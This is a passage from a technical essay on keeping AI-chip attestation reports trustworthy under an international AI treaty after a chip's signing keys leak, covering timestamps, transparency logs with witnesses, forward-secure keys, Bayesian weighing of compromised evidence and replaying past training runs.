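2. For the next certificate in the chain, find revocation data that is older than the cut-off, along with proof that both the data and the certificate existed by then. If there are none, the result is "indeterminate".
3. If the certificate has been revoked, move the cut-off back to the revocation date. If it hasn't, but the revocation data is too old to rely on, move the cut-off back to the day the issuer published the data.
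4. If a cryptographic algorithm involved has since become unreliable, move the cut-off back to the last day it was sound.
5. Repeat for each certificate down to the signer's.

A signature passes this test if there is proof that it existed by the final cut-off. Under the chain model described in the previous section, a revocation moves the cut-off only if it was made because the key was compromised or for an unknown reason. Routinely retiring a sound key therefore does not affect a manufacturer's old evidence.

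For State A, only the chips' own certificates have been revoked, so the cut-off is 1 September of Year 3. According to a note in ETSI's draft, the procedure assumes that the owner controlled the key until the date the cut-off moves to. That assumption is reasonable for an office worker whose smart card goes missing, but in State A's case it is in dispute. To apply the rule as its supporters intend, the treaty body would need to use the invalidity date in step 3 or persuade the manufacturer to backdate the revocation.

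ETSI also accepts proofs of existence other than timestamps. A verifier can use proofs from a trusted archive, a time reported by a notary or another witness, or the time when the verifier itself received a document. The treaty body's own record that a report arrived on 10 March of Year 1 could therefore count. The standard lets the verifier decide whether to trust such a record, and a state that disputes a finding may well argue that the record should not be trusted.

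### Renewing timestamps before they fail

A timestamp is a signed statement, so it has the same weaknesses as the report it protects. The authority's certificate will expire, and the hash function or signature scheme may become breakable. Findings under a treaty could easily still matter by then. ETSI gives the example of a signature made with a 2,400-bit key for RSA, a widely used signature scheme. In 2013, experts assumed such a key would be secure for about 20 years. The signature can still be verified after 25 years if a newer timestamp, made with a key of about 5,300 bits, is added before the 2,400-bit key becomes insecure.

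*RFC 4998 ERS* (Gondrom, 2007) sets out a format for this kind of renewal and for timestamping many objects at once. If State A has 10,000 accelerators, the monitor can build a hash tree each day by hashing the 10,000 reports, hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating until one hash, the root, is left. The monitor then needs only one timestamp a day, on the root. To show later that a particular report was in the tree, it produces the report, the 14 or so neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root, and the timestamp. It can delete one report without invalidating the proof for the others.

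There are two kinds of renewal. Brandner and Hunter (2004) call the simpler one timestamp renewal in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an early draft of the same standard. The archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new timestamp on the result. According to the documentation for Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, part of a cryptography library, this is the remedy when the old timestamp or its signature algorithm weakens. The other kind, hash-tree renewal, is for a weakening hash function. It takes more work because the archive has to hash the original reports again with a stronger function. If it only timestamped the old hashes again, someone who could break the old function might construct a different report with the same hash, and the new timestamp would cover both.

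Either way, the archive has to renew its timestamps before anyone can exploit the weakness. Once somebody can forge old timestamps, a new one proves only that a possibly forged timestamp existed on the day of the renewal. The treaty body can schedule renewals before certificates expire, and cryptographers usually warn when an algorithm is weakening. Renewal is less dependable against the theft of an authority's key, which happens without warning, although any token already covered by another authority's timestamp before the theft would be safe.

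### If the timestamping authority's key leaks

Someone who steals a timestamping key can make tokens with any date. If they also have a chip's attestation key, they can forge a complete report for 10 March of Year 1, including the timestamp.

Adams and colleagues say that if a timestamping authority's key is stolen, its certificate must be revoked and no token signed with that key can be trusted, whatever its date. Their standard lets old signatures survive a leak of the signer's key, but for the authority's own key it starts from the same rule as those who would discard all evidence signed with a compromised key. If an authority retires a key that never leaked, tokens from before the revocation remain valid, provided that the revocation entry gives the reason. If it gives no reason, all tokens signed with that key count as invalid.

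There are two ways to recover some trust in timestamps after a timestamping authority's key is stolen. The authority can keep an audit trail of every token it issues, which may make it possible to tell genuine tokens from backdated ones. A token for 10 March of Year 1 whose serial number is missing from the trail is presumably a forgery, provided the thief could not edit the trail. Alternatively, the requester can get tokens from two different authorities from the start.

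Two timestamping authorities seem well worth using under a treaty. One could be in a country that State A trusts and the other in a country that its rivals trust, and a forger would need both authorities' keys to backdate a report. With one hash tree a day, the second authority adds only one daily token.

The new arrangement is better than the old one, even though the treaty body still relies on a key that could leak. State A has thousands of attestation keys in its own buildings, with years to work on them. An authority has only a handful of keys, which it can guard in one place and which State A never possesses.

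### Checking a report against the data of its own day

Verifying an attestation report takes more than the certificate checks that ETSI describes. The result also depends on the reference values and on which firmware versions the manufacturer considers secure, and both change over time. The firmware described in a report from March of Year 1 will probably be out of date by Year 3, so a verifier that uses only current data may reject the report even if no key has leaked.

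The natural solution is to check the report against the certificates, reference values and security status that applied on the day it was signed. The procedure in RFC 5280 checks a certificate at the current date. Software may also support past dates, but the RFC provides no mechanism for checking a date outside the certificate's validity period. The treaty body would therefore need verification software that accepts past dates, and it would need to have kept the data from the signing date. For example, NVIDIA's certificate status service reports the current status, so the monitor should save and timestamp the service's responses each day, along with the reference values and any lists of insecure firmware.

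This kind of check tests whether a careful verifier would have accepted the report at the time. For State A the answer is always yes, because nobody outside knew of the flaw until 1 September of Year 3. The check leaves out everything learned since, including the compromise.

Foreshadow is a real example. A report that a fully patched machine signed on 1 March 2018 would presumably pass a check against the security status Intel was publishing that day. Yet Intel had already known for eight weeks that somebody could have forged such a report, and it didn't publish its advisory until more than five months later.

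The treaty body should therefore use the reference values of March of Year 1 to interpret what the chip reported, and the most recent information about the key to decide whether to believe it. ETSI likewise requires a verifier that has several pieces of revocation data about one certificate to use the one issued latest. Firmware is harder to handle, because a notice that a version is insecure doesn't show when somebody first exploited it. The manufacturer would need to publish something like an invalidity date for firmware, and would often have to guess the date.

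### Three reports under three dates

On 2 September of Year 3, the treaty body rechecks three of State A's reports. The first is dated 10 March of Year 1 and the second 10 October of Year 2, and each got a timestamp on the day it was signed. The third is also dated 10 March of Year 1, but it has no timestamp, and the body kept no record of receiving it. The result depends on which of the three candidate invalidity dates the body adopts.

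| Report | 1 January, Year 1 | 1 July, Year 2 | 1 September, Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March, Year 1, timestamped | Not accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 10 October, Year 2, timestamped | Not accepted | Not accepted | Accepted |
| Dated 10 March, Year 1, no timestamp | Not accepted | Not accepted | Not accepted |

If the invalidity date is 1 January of Year 1, timestamps make no difference. State A's chips began signing that day, so no reports predate it and all of them are discarded.

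If the invalidity date is 1 July of Year 2, the timestamped report from March of Year 1 is good evidence. A thief who got the key in July could write the March date in a forged report, but could not get a genuine timestamp from sixteen months earlier. The October report fails because its timestamp is about three months after the invalidity date. It may still be true, but the body can no longer show that from the signature.

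If the cutoff is 1 September of Year 3, both timestamped reports pass. Software that ignores the invalidity date and reads only an unamended revocation date gives the same result.

The report without a timestamp fails under all three invalidity dates, although it may be just as genuine as the timestamped one. The body can prove only that it existed on 2 September of Year 3, a day after the latest of those dates. Even a late timestamp would have helped. If the body had put all its Year 1 reports in a hash tree when it closed the finding on 31 December of Year 1, and had the root timestamped, it could prove that this report existed six months before 1 July of Year 2. It would then accept the report under the two later invalidity dates. If it had waited until 31 December of Year 2, the report would pass only under the latest. Timestamping old reports this way takes little effort, and a treaty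 body that has neglected timestamps should probably do it now, before it hears of any leak.

### Existence and origin

A timestamp shows that a report existed by a certain time, but not that a real chip made it. The timestamping authority receives a hash, and the request doesn't identify the sender. The authority would sign the hash of a forged report, or of any other data, in the same way.

Timestamps are still useful against anyone who gets the key late, including State A. If its engineers first extracted the keys in July of Year 2, they could forge reports from then on, but they could not replace an embarrassing report from Year 1 in the monitor's files.

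A timestamp also doesn't show that only one report exists for a given day. State A could prepare a true report and a false one for the same day, have both timestamped in private, and decide later which to submit. The monitor can prevent this by requiring same-day delivery and requesting the timestamps itself, or the parties can record the reports in a public log.

None of this helps if State A had the keys from the first morning, because every forged report would carry a genuine timestamp matching its stated date. Only the invalidity date would determine whether the treaty body accepted those reports.

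## Fixing the order of events with public logs and changing keys

Timestamps require the treaty body to rely on the timestamping authority and on the monitor that keeps the reports, and rival states may not agree on whom to trust in either role. A transparency log reduces this dependence because it is a public record meant only to be added to, and readers can detect if its operator alters earlier entries. Forward-secure signatures also reduce it, because the chip replaces its private key at regular intervals and erases the old one, so a thief who gets today's key can't forge signatures from last year.

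### A hash tree over eight reports

Unlike the separate daily hash trees described in the previous section, a transparency log keeps all its entries in a single growing tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define such a tree for website certificates in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, but it works for any data.

Suppose a log holds eight reports. The operator hashes them in pairs as before, and the steps from report 3 up to the root are:

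H(3) = Hash(0, report 3)

H(3–4) = Hash(1, H(3), H(4))

H(1–4) = Hash(1, H(1–2), H(3–4))

H(1–8) = Hash(1, H(1–4), H(5–8))

The 0 marks a report and the 1 marks a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a report. The operator signs the root, H(1–8), with the number of entries. This signed statement is the log's tree head.

To prove that report 3 is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes, H(4), H(1–2) and H(5–8). A reader who has report 3 computes H(3), combines it with H(4) to get H(3–4), combines that with H(1–2) to get H(1–4), and combines that with H(5–8). If the result equals the root in the tree head, the report is in the log. The reader doesn't need to see the other seven reports.

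Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. If State A has 10,000 accelerators, it will have logged 9.73 million reports by the time the flaw becomes public. The proof for any one of them needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

### Showing that nothing was removed

An operator could still remove an embarrassing report overnight, rebuild the tree and sign a new root. A consistency proof prevents this. Suppose State B, a rival of State A, saved the tree head when the log held six reports. The root at that point was

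Hash(1, H(1–4), H(5–6)).

The log now holds eight reports, and State B wants to know whether its six are still there. The operator supplies H(1–4), H(5–6) and H(7–8). State B recomputes the old root from H(1–4) and H(5–6), and then the new root as

Hash(1, H(1–4), Hash(1, H(5–6), H(7–8))).

If both results match the tree heads, the first six reports are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had altered report 3, H(1–4) would be different, and the operator could not find hashes that produce both roots. State B only needs to keep the old tree head to make this check years later. For State A's 9.73 million reports, the proof needs at most 25 hashes.

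This makes the theft of a log's key less damaging than the theft of a timestamping key. A thief with the log's key can sign a new tree head, but if he inserts a forged report among the entries for March of Year 1, the new root will be inconsistent with every tree head that other people have saved since then. He can still add the forgery at the end of the log, but its position there shows that it arrived late.

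A log records entries in the order they arrive, which, the IETF warns in its general architecture for such logs, may not be the order in which they were signed. An entry's position therefore limits how late the chip could have signed it, and the monitor's nonce limits how early. The treaty body could also enter the manufacturer's revocation notices in the same log. Any report that precedes a notice in the log must have been signed before the notice was logged, regardless of the time shown on any clock.

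### Two versions of one log

The proofs check entries against a tree head, but they don't show that everybody has the same tree head. A dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing the treaty body one that contains a certain report and State B one that doesn't, and both readers would receive valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log operator can defeat their checks this way. They conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedy to others.

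The usual remedy is a set of witnesses. A witness is an independent party that keeps the latest tree head it has seen from a log. The log's operator sends the witness each new tree head with a consistency proof, and the witness adds its own signature only if the new tree extends the old one. Readers reject any tree head without enough of these cosignatures. The work is light because a witness only has to store one tree head per log, as Valsorda points out in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*.

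In Valsorda's example, a log has ten witnesses and ordinary readers require cosignatures from three. The operator could show one tree to three witnesses and another tree to three others. To prevent this, the people who monitor the log for bad entries need cosignatures from at least eight of the ten, because any eight witnesses include at least one of any three. In general, a group of *a* witnesses and a group of *b*, drawn from the same *n*, share at least *a* + *b* − *n* members. That overlap has to be larger than the number of witnesses who might dishonestly sign both versions.

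The calculation assumes that all readers choose witnesses from the same list. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency log project, observed that if two readers trust entirely separate sets of witnesses, a log can show each set a different tree without anyone noticing. The contributor called this case somewhat pathological, but it should be expected among rival states, because each would prefer witnesses from its own allies.

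So the rivals need a common list of witnesses, and its size matters. Suppose State A's bloc, its rivals and a group of neutral countries each run three of nine witnesses. If readers require seven cosignatures, any bloc can halt the log by withdrawing its witnesses. If they require six, two groups of six may share only three members, and a bloc that controls those three can help the operator show two versions of the log. A tenth witness, run by the treaty body, solves both problems. With seven cosignatures required out of ten, any two groups of seven share at least four witnesses, one more than a bloc has, and the log can keep running if one bloc withdraws. Two blocs working together could still defeat this arrangement, though blocs with opposed interests would be unlikely to cooperate.

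Even an ideal set of witnesses doesn't ensure that a log's entries are true. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that witnesses ignore what the entries contain. A witness to a firmware log can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate. Likewise, a witness to State A's log couldn't tell whether a chip report is legitimate.

### Logs in use

Certificate Transparency is the best-known system of this kind. A hacker may get a certificate for somebody else's website by tricking or breaking into a certificate issuer. If issuers log all their certificates, website owners can search the logs for ones they never asked for. According to DigiCert (2026), a large issuer, Google's Chrome browser required issuers to begin logging every website certificate by 15 June 2026. According to the security publisher Feisty Duck, the first log built to a newer, simpler design costs only about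 $10,000 a year to run.

These logs are poor archives, however. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer, divides its logs by the expiry dates of the certificates they accept, and closes each log some time after its period ends. McPherrin (2026), in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*, announced the first closures of logs for 2025 that January. Let's Encrypt has also retired all its logs of the older design, which Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, had scheduled to shut down on 28 February 2026. Closing old logs is sensible for website certificates, which nobody needs once they expire, but a treaty body may want to reopen a finding after ten years, so each party should keep its own copy. The hashes of State A's 9.73 million reports would take up about 311 megabytes.

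Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has a public log called Rekor. It is keeping version 1 of the log as the default for the foreseeable future because moving everyone to version 2 would break some existing software, and the later switch to quantum-resistant cryptography will break more. Version 2 is in production for anyone who chooses it, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool, AICR, that uses it by default. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that version 2 no longer issues signed timestamps, so the log now establishes only the order of entries, and a separate authority supplies the time. Version 2 also launched without the protection of built-in witnessing, which the announcement promised "soon".

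SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is probably the design closest to what a treaty would need. It extends the idea to signed statements about any product. The IETF published the architecture as a proposed standard in June 2026. In late November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page showed the companion programming interface in final editing and listed dozens of related documents. The drafts include one on hardware and cloud computing and another on tying the release of an AI model to attested machines.

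A SCITT log checks the signature on each statement before accepting it, and it must publish its admission rules as log entries. It gives the submitter a receipt that anyone can verify offline. Several logs can register the same statement, so State A and its rivals could each run a log and refuse any report without receipts from both. A forger would then have to corrupt both logs to backdate a report.

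SCITT's advice on stolen keys fits a treaty less well. The IETF says a log whose receipt key has leaked can roll back to a point before the compromise and continue with a new key. A treaty log that did this would lose honest reports from after that point. Somebody would also have to decide when the log's key was compromised, which is the same problem the treaty body already has with the chips. Saved tree heads with the witnesses' cosignatures protect better because readers can use them to confirm the old entries without relying on the stolen key.

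### What the log would reveal

Nobody can delete an entry from a log, so anything State A reveals there stays public. State A will presumably refuse to publish what its data centres run, but it can log a hash of each report instead, as SCITT allows. Valsorda warns that outsiders can uncover predictable data behind a hash, such as email addresses, by hashing guesses until one matches. A chip report contains the monitor's random number, so guessing shouldn't work for anyone who doesn't know that number.

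Anyone reading the log could still work out from the number and timing of entries how many chips State A has and when some are down. To prevent this, State A could build a daily tree over all its reports and log only the root. Each declared chip would have a fixed position in the tree, known to the treaty body but not to the public. The fixed positions would prevent State A from hiding two versions of one chip's report in the same tree and choosing between them later.

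The parties must also agree who keeps the full reports. Valsorda notes that when the operator of a log of encryption keys doesn't produce an original, others can't tell whether the operator lost it or is withholding incriminating data. The treaty body will face the same difficulty if State A holds the reports and says it has lost those for March of Year 1, so the treaty should specify in advance what a missing report counts as. If the monitor holds them, State A has to trust it not to leak them. In 2021, arms control researchers proposed a compromise for inspection photographs, in which the host keeps the images and may redact part of one, and cryptographic checks let the inspector confirm that the rest is genuine.

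Finally, the treaty needs a deadline for logging reports, just as it needs one for delivering them.

### Keys that the chip erases

A log requires no change to the chip, so it could cover accelerators that State A has already installed. Forward-secure signatures require a change to the chip or at least its firmware, but they protect old reports even if nobody logged them. *Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* (2002) credits the idea to Anderson and the formal definition to Bellare and Miner's *A forward-secure digital signature scheme* (1999).

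Their definition divides the life of a key into numbered periods. The public key never changes. The private key does, and at the end of period *i* the signer computes

SKᵢ₊₁ = Update(SKᵢ)

and erases SKᵢ. Every signature states its period. The attacker can request signatures as in the standard contest, but in some period *b* he also breaks in and gets the private key SK*b*. He wins if he can produce a valid signature for an earlier period on a message that the signer didn't sign in that period.

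A signature scheme is forward-secure if an attacker who steals the current key has only a negligible chance of forging a signature for an earlier period. The attacker can still forge signatures for the current period and later ones. Bellare and Miner proved their scheme secure assuming that factoring large numbers is hard and treating the hash function as ideal.

A simpler construction uses a chain of hashes and a hash tree. Suppose State A's chips will use a new key each month for 64 months.

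1. Before leaving the factory, the chip picks a random secret *s*₁ and computes *s*₂ = Hash(*s*₁), *s*₃ = Hash(*s*₂) and so on up to *s*₆₄.
2. Using a separate function, it derives an ordinary pair of signing keys from each secret.
3. It builds a hash tree over the 64 public keys. The root serves as the chip's permanent public key, and the manufacturer certifies it. The chip then erases every secret except *s*₁.
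4. Each month, the chip signs its reports with that month's private key. It attaches the month's public key and the six hashes that prove its place in the tree.
5. At the end of the month, it computes the next secret and erases the old one, together with the old private key.

A thief who breaks into the chip in July of Year 2, which is month 19, gets *s*₁₉ and can hash forward to the keys for every later month. He can't reverse the hash to get *s*₁₈, so the reports from the first 18 months keep their value against him even if nobody timestamped them. For the same reason, a signer can't cast doubt on last year's signatures by leaking this month's key.

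The erasure has to work. EthSystems' *Forward-Secure Signatures*, a page of design notes, warns that makers of signing hardware have shipped products with broken hashing or erasure. The chip also has to move to the next key on time. If State A keeps a few chips switched off from January of Year 1 and learns to extract keys a year later, those chips will still hold January's secret. The monitor should therefore require regular reports from every chip and distrust all the unused keys of any chip that stops reporting.

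### Changing keys for monitoring video

Researchers in nuclear safeguards proposed something similar in 2023 for surveillance systems that send data from inspected sites. The two ends first use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to agree on a shared secret over an open line, then use a hash function to make a new key for every message. The researchers call the protocol "self-healing" because someone who steals a key can't use it to decrypt earlier or later messages. They were building a demonstration system and had not deployed the protocol.

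The technique, known as ratcheting, comes from messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) explains how Signal's version protects both earlier and later messages. Each new key comes from a calculation that nobody can reverse, so a thief who steals the current key can't recover earlier ones. The two parties also keep mixing in the results of new Diffie–Hellman exchanges, so a thief who has an old key can't calculate later ones. The 64-month construction lacks this second protection, so a thief who breaks into it can sign until somebody revokes the key.

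Ratcheting is less useful when the monitor has to convince somebody else. *The Double Ratchet* (Alwen, Coretti and Dodis, 2019) describes how Signal authenticates each message with a fresh symmetric key that the sender and receiver share. The monitor can be confident that a video frame came from the camera, because only the camera and the monitor could have produced its authentication code. But the treaty body can't rule out that the monitor made the frame itself, and State A would certainly raise that possibility if accused of cheating. If a third party will judge the evidence, the camera should sign its frames as well.

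### When the chip can recompute an erased key

Erasing a key doesn't protect it if the chip can compute it again. Processors usually keep their permanent secret in fuses, which the manufacturer sets once, and derive other keys from it. Suppose State A's chips had been designed to compute each month's secret from the fused secret and the number of the month. A thief who read the fuses in Year 3 could then compute every key back to January of Year 1, even if the chip had erased them.

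Intel's SGX keeps old keys available so that security updates don't lock customers out of data they encrypted earlier. An SGX processor derives keys from its permanent secrets and its security version number. After an update, an enclave can request the key for its current version or for an earlier one, but a machine still on the old version can't get the new key. Because earlier keys remain available, a later break can expose them, which forward security is supposed to prevent.

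According to van Schaik and colleagues, an SGX machine encrypts its attestation key with keys that only the Quoting Enclave can get. The encrypted copy is kept in ordinary storage that the owner controls. Even if the enclave erased an old attestation key, the owner could have saved the encrypted file. Anyone who later broke the updated enclave could derive the older encryption key and decrypt the saved file.

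In AMD's chain of version seeds, described in the first section, each older seed is computed from a newer one, so a thief with an old seed can't compute newer ones. A forward-secure chain runs the other way and protects old secrets from a thief who has a newer one. A single hash chain can't do both, but a chip could use two chains with unrelated secrets and sign every report with a key from each, as long as neither chain started from a root that stayed in the chip.

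Real erasure requires the chip to have either internal memory that it can overwrite or a supply of secrets that it can destroy. In principle, a designer could store 64 separate 256-bit secrets in 16,384 fuses and have the chip destroy one secret at the end of each month by blowing all of that secret's remaining fuses. A state laboratory might still find physical traces of the destroyed secrets, so somebody would need to test this before a treaty relied on it.

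### Three kinds of forgery

Once the flaw becomes public on 1 September of Year 3, anyone with one of State A's chips can try to extract its key and sign a report dated 10 March of Year 1. A log stops this forgery because no tree head from that March covers the report. A forward-secure key also stops it because the chip has already erased the secret for that March. The log also stops some forgeries that a forward-secure key can't. A thief who stole the chip's secret in July of Year 2 can compute the key for that October and, in Year 3, use it to sign a report dated 10 October of Year 2. The signature matches the key for that date, but the report is missing from October's log.

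If the same thief forges the October report on 10 October and logs it that day, both methods fail, because he has the right key and the entry is in the right place. The log may still help someone notice the forgery. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes how software maintainers can watch a log and get an alert soon after it records a release they didn't make. An honest State A could likewise watch for reports its chips didn't send, and any reader who can match entries to chips could spot two reports from one chip on one day.

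That safeguard works only if someone who can recognise a false entry eventually looks, a condition Valsorda states for all such logs. In Certificate Transparency, a website's owner can recognise a false certificate for the site and has good reason to search for one. But if State A is forging its own reports, it is the party best placed to recognise the forgeries and has no reason to expose them.

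A state that extracted *s*₁ on the first day defeats both methods, as it defeats timestamps. It can compute every month's key and log its false reports on time, and ten honest witnesses will confirm that the log is in order. It loses only the chance to replace a report later or to accuse the monitor of altering one.

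## The view that old signatures should be weighed with other evidence

Even where timestamps and logs can't settle whether the old reports are true, the treaty body may have other evidence of what State A's data centres did, such as electricity readings or the memories of staff. Some people would therefore keep the old reports and consider them alongside this other evidence, but give them less weight than before. They treat a report from a compromised chip like testimony from a witness who turns out to have had a chance to lie. How much weight the report loses depends on how easily a cheat could have produced the same one.

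### The value of a clean report

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, makes this exact. Let *V* be the treaty body's estimate, before it reads any reports, of the probability that State A violated the treaty. Let *f* be the probability that a violator would manage to produce a clean report anyway, and assume that a compliant state always produces one. The probability of a violation, given a clean report, is then

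*V* × *f* / (*V* × *f* + 1 − *V*).

Suppose *V* is 10% and, while everyone believes the keys are safe, *f* is 0.01. Out of 1,000 states like State A, 100 would be violators. One of those violators and all 900 compliant states would produce clean reports, so the chance that a state with a clean report is a violator is 1 in 901, or about 0.1%.

Now the flaw becomes public, and the treaty body raises *f* to 0.5. Fifty violators would produce clean reports, so the chance is 50 in 950, or about 5.3%. All of these inputs are invented, and nobody has measured them for any chip or state.

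The disclosure makes a violation almost fifty times as likely as the body had thought, but 5.3% is still lower than the 10% it started with, so the report is still some evidence against a violation. If *f* were 1, the formula would give exactly 10%, the same as with no report. People who would discard everything signed with the key are in effect assuming that *f* is 1, meaning that a violator could certainly have forged the report.

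Suppose the body also has an independent check that catches 80% of violations, and the check finds nothing. Ten of the fifty violators would get past it, leaving 10 violators in 910, or about 1.1%. The check restores most of the confidence lost after the disclosure, but the remaining doubt is still ten times what it was before.

Whether that is good enough depends on the standard of proof. Baker and colleagues give 90% confidence in compliance as an example of what a monitor might accept. With these numbers, the treaty body would have been 90% confident before reading any reports, which suggests the threshold should be higher. If it were 95%, the disclosure alone would lower confidence to 94.7% and overturn the finding of compliance, and the clean check would raise confidence to 98.9% and restore the finding.

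The trace of misuse from 1 July of Year 2 is evidence too. If such a trace were three times as likely when State A is cheating as when it isn't, the 5.3% would rise to about 14%, above the starting point. If traces like this mostly come from foreign spies, the figure might hardly change. Bayes' rule can't settle which is right, but to apply it the body has to consider how often such a trace would appear if State A were cheating and how often if it weren't.

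This approach also avoids the all-or-nothing cutoff of an invalidity date. The body could set *f* to 0.05 for March of Year 1 and 0.5 for October of Year 2, which gives a 0.6% chance of a violation in March and 5.3% in October. The body would still need a basis for estimating when the keys might have leaked.

### Why 365 reports are not 365 pieces of evidence

State A delivers a report every day, but applying the formula 365 times would be valid only if each forgery attempt were independent of the others. In that case, a violator with an even chance of forging each report would have about a 1 in 10¹¹⁰ chance of forging a whole year of them, and the treaty body could ignore the compromise.

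The mistake is to treat the reports as separate tests. A violator that has the key passes every day, and one without it will probably fail on the first. Let *k* be the chance that a violator has the key, and *q* the chance that it could get a false report accepted on a given day without it. For *n* daily reports,

P(all clean, given a violation) = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *q*ⁿ.

With *k* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.01, the result is 0.505 for one report and 0.5 for 365 reports. The chance of a violation is about 5.3% in both cases. The 364 reports after the first add almost no evidence because they also depend on whether State A had the key.

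The other reports add information because each covers a different day of the year, but they can't make up for doubt about the key.

Reports from different chips are slightly better evidence. Engineers who can extract one chip's key can presumably extract the others, but extracting many may take a lot of work. If each extraction took a technician one day, 10,000 chips would keep forty people busy for a year, and the work would be harder to keep secret with forty people involved than with one.

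The body could make the same mistake when it adds other checks, by assuming that they are independent. Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification "largely independent", and only the layer built into the AI chips uses the attestation keys. But a state that forges reports has probably also planned how to get past other checks, such as electricity meters. If violators able to forge reports would get past the second check 60% of the time instead of 20%, a clean result would leave a 3.2% chance of a violation instead of 1.1%. Even an excellent check on declared data centres would not detect a hidden one, and Baker and colleagues note that a rational violator picks whichever part of the system is least likely to catch it.

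Separate hardware doesn't guarantee independence either. Ansari describes a proposal for a security processor that sits beside each AI chip in a sealed enclosure, keeps records of the chip's work and destroys its own secrets if anyone breaks in. Its records would still be trustworthy if the chip's key leaked, but they might not be if the same company had made the same design error in both devices.

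### What could check Year 1 again

A new check on an old year requires material that somebody kept at the time. The check adds much less evidence if only a report signed with the compromised key connects that material to Year 1.

| Check | What somebody must have kept | Does it depend on the chip's key? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running training | Snapshots of the model, the data, code, settings and random seed | No, if the monitor received hashes at the time and uses other hardware |
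| Testing old models | The models themselves | No, on the same conditions |
| Network taps | Hashes of the traffic, and the traffic itself | No |
| Electricity meters | Readings, seals and baselines for approved work | No, though a meter may have a key of its own |
| Inspections | The chips, camera footage and inspectors' notes | No |
| Intelligence | The agencies' own archives | No |

Missing material is also some evidence of a violation. Suppose one compliant state in ten would have lost its training records by Year 3, but half of all violators would claim to have lost theirs. If State A can't produce its records, the chance of a violation rises from 5.3% to about 22%. Such a loss would be more suspicious if the treaty specified exactly what to keep, because careless but honest states would have less excuse.

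### Re-running old training

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in a long series of small steps. A method from 2021 called Proof-of-Learning uses this to check a training run without repeating all of it:

1. During training, the host regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment. It also records the data it used between checkpoints.
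2. The monitor later picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. A trusted computer loads the first checkpoint of each pair, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the second.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that states could set up a registry of the necessary records within a year. It estimates that a way to re-run the work in a data centre that both sides trust would take one to five years to develop.

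The monitor can get by with a fairly small sample. If State A falsified a fraction *p* of its records, and the monitor checks *k* of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of records are false. In that case, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of detecting the false reporting, however many records there are. If 1% of the records were false, 300 checks would be about as likely to detect it.

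The comparison in step 3 is rarely exact. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that repeating a training run on clean machines doesn't give a bit-for-bit identical model, so a mismatch between hashes proves nothing. The monitor therefore needs the old checkpoints as well as their hashes, and a rule for how much difference to tolerate. Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. Reproducing a finished model's answers is easier. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that the answers can match exactly if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same, so the treaty body might want to keep a few of State A's old accelerators.

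A bigger problem is that State A could invent a training run. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. One is to join stretches of different runs. Each stretch passes when the monitor repeats it, and a random sample will probably miss the few joins, so the monitor should also run a test that takes little compute on every stretch. Another is to submit "training" code that only copies in finished weights hidden among the data.

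One defence against invented runs is to look for signs that the model memorised the data it had just seen. The treaty body can still do this in Year 3 if it has the checkpoints and the data. Another defence is to make the host start from random weights and use the data in a random order, without letting it choose either. This has to be set up before training begins, so it is only available if the rules for Year 1 required it.

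The checkpoint hashes also have to date from the time. If the monitor received them in Year 1, State A must have prepared any false record by then. If State A first presents its checkpoints in Year 3, it has had two years to invent a convincing history, using all its accelerators.

Newer designs differ in how much they keep. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for customers who pay someone else to train a model, requires the trainer to regularly save the weights and whatever else a replay needs. The trainer commits to the whole record before learning which parts the auditors will replay. *SciCheck* (2026), designed for scientific research, saves space by combining the checkpoints from each pass through the data into one hash and keeping only the segments selected for checking. That is enough for a routine audit, but a treaty body that used it and later reopened Year 1 could only repeat the checks it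 had already made, because the rest of the record would be gone.

Storing old prompts and answers costs little. Baker and colleagues estimate that a month of storage costs on the order of 0.01% as much as processing them with a large model, so three years would cost less than 1%. Secrecy is a better reason than cost to delete them, since they may include medical records or classified documents. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own data, which would also put it outside State A's direct control. Alternatively, the monitor could choose a random sample by looking only at hashes, and the host would store only that sample.

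Even a perfect re-run shows only that State A did the training it declared. State A might also have trained something else on the same chips.

### Testing old models

If State A still has the models it ran in Year 1, the treaty body can test whether they were the approved ones and whether they had forbidden capabilities. A hash that the monitor received in Year 1 would prevent State A from substituting a model without those capabilities. If only a signed chip report links the model to Year 1, the treaty body could get an accurate test result for the wrong model.

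Old models and code may become easier to judge over time. Baker and colleagues suggest saving programs until methods for detecting malicious code improve. A state planning to cheat this year would then have to evade detection methods that don't exist yet.

### Network taps

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device hashes the traffic and sends the monitor only the hashes. Later, the monitor can demand the data behind any hash, and the host must submit it to a secure facility for checking.

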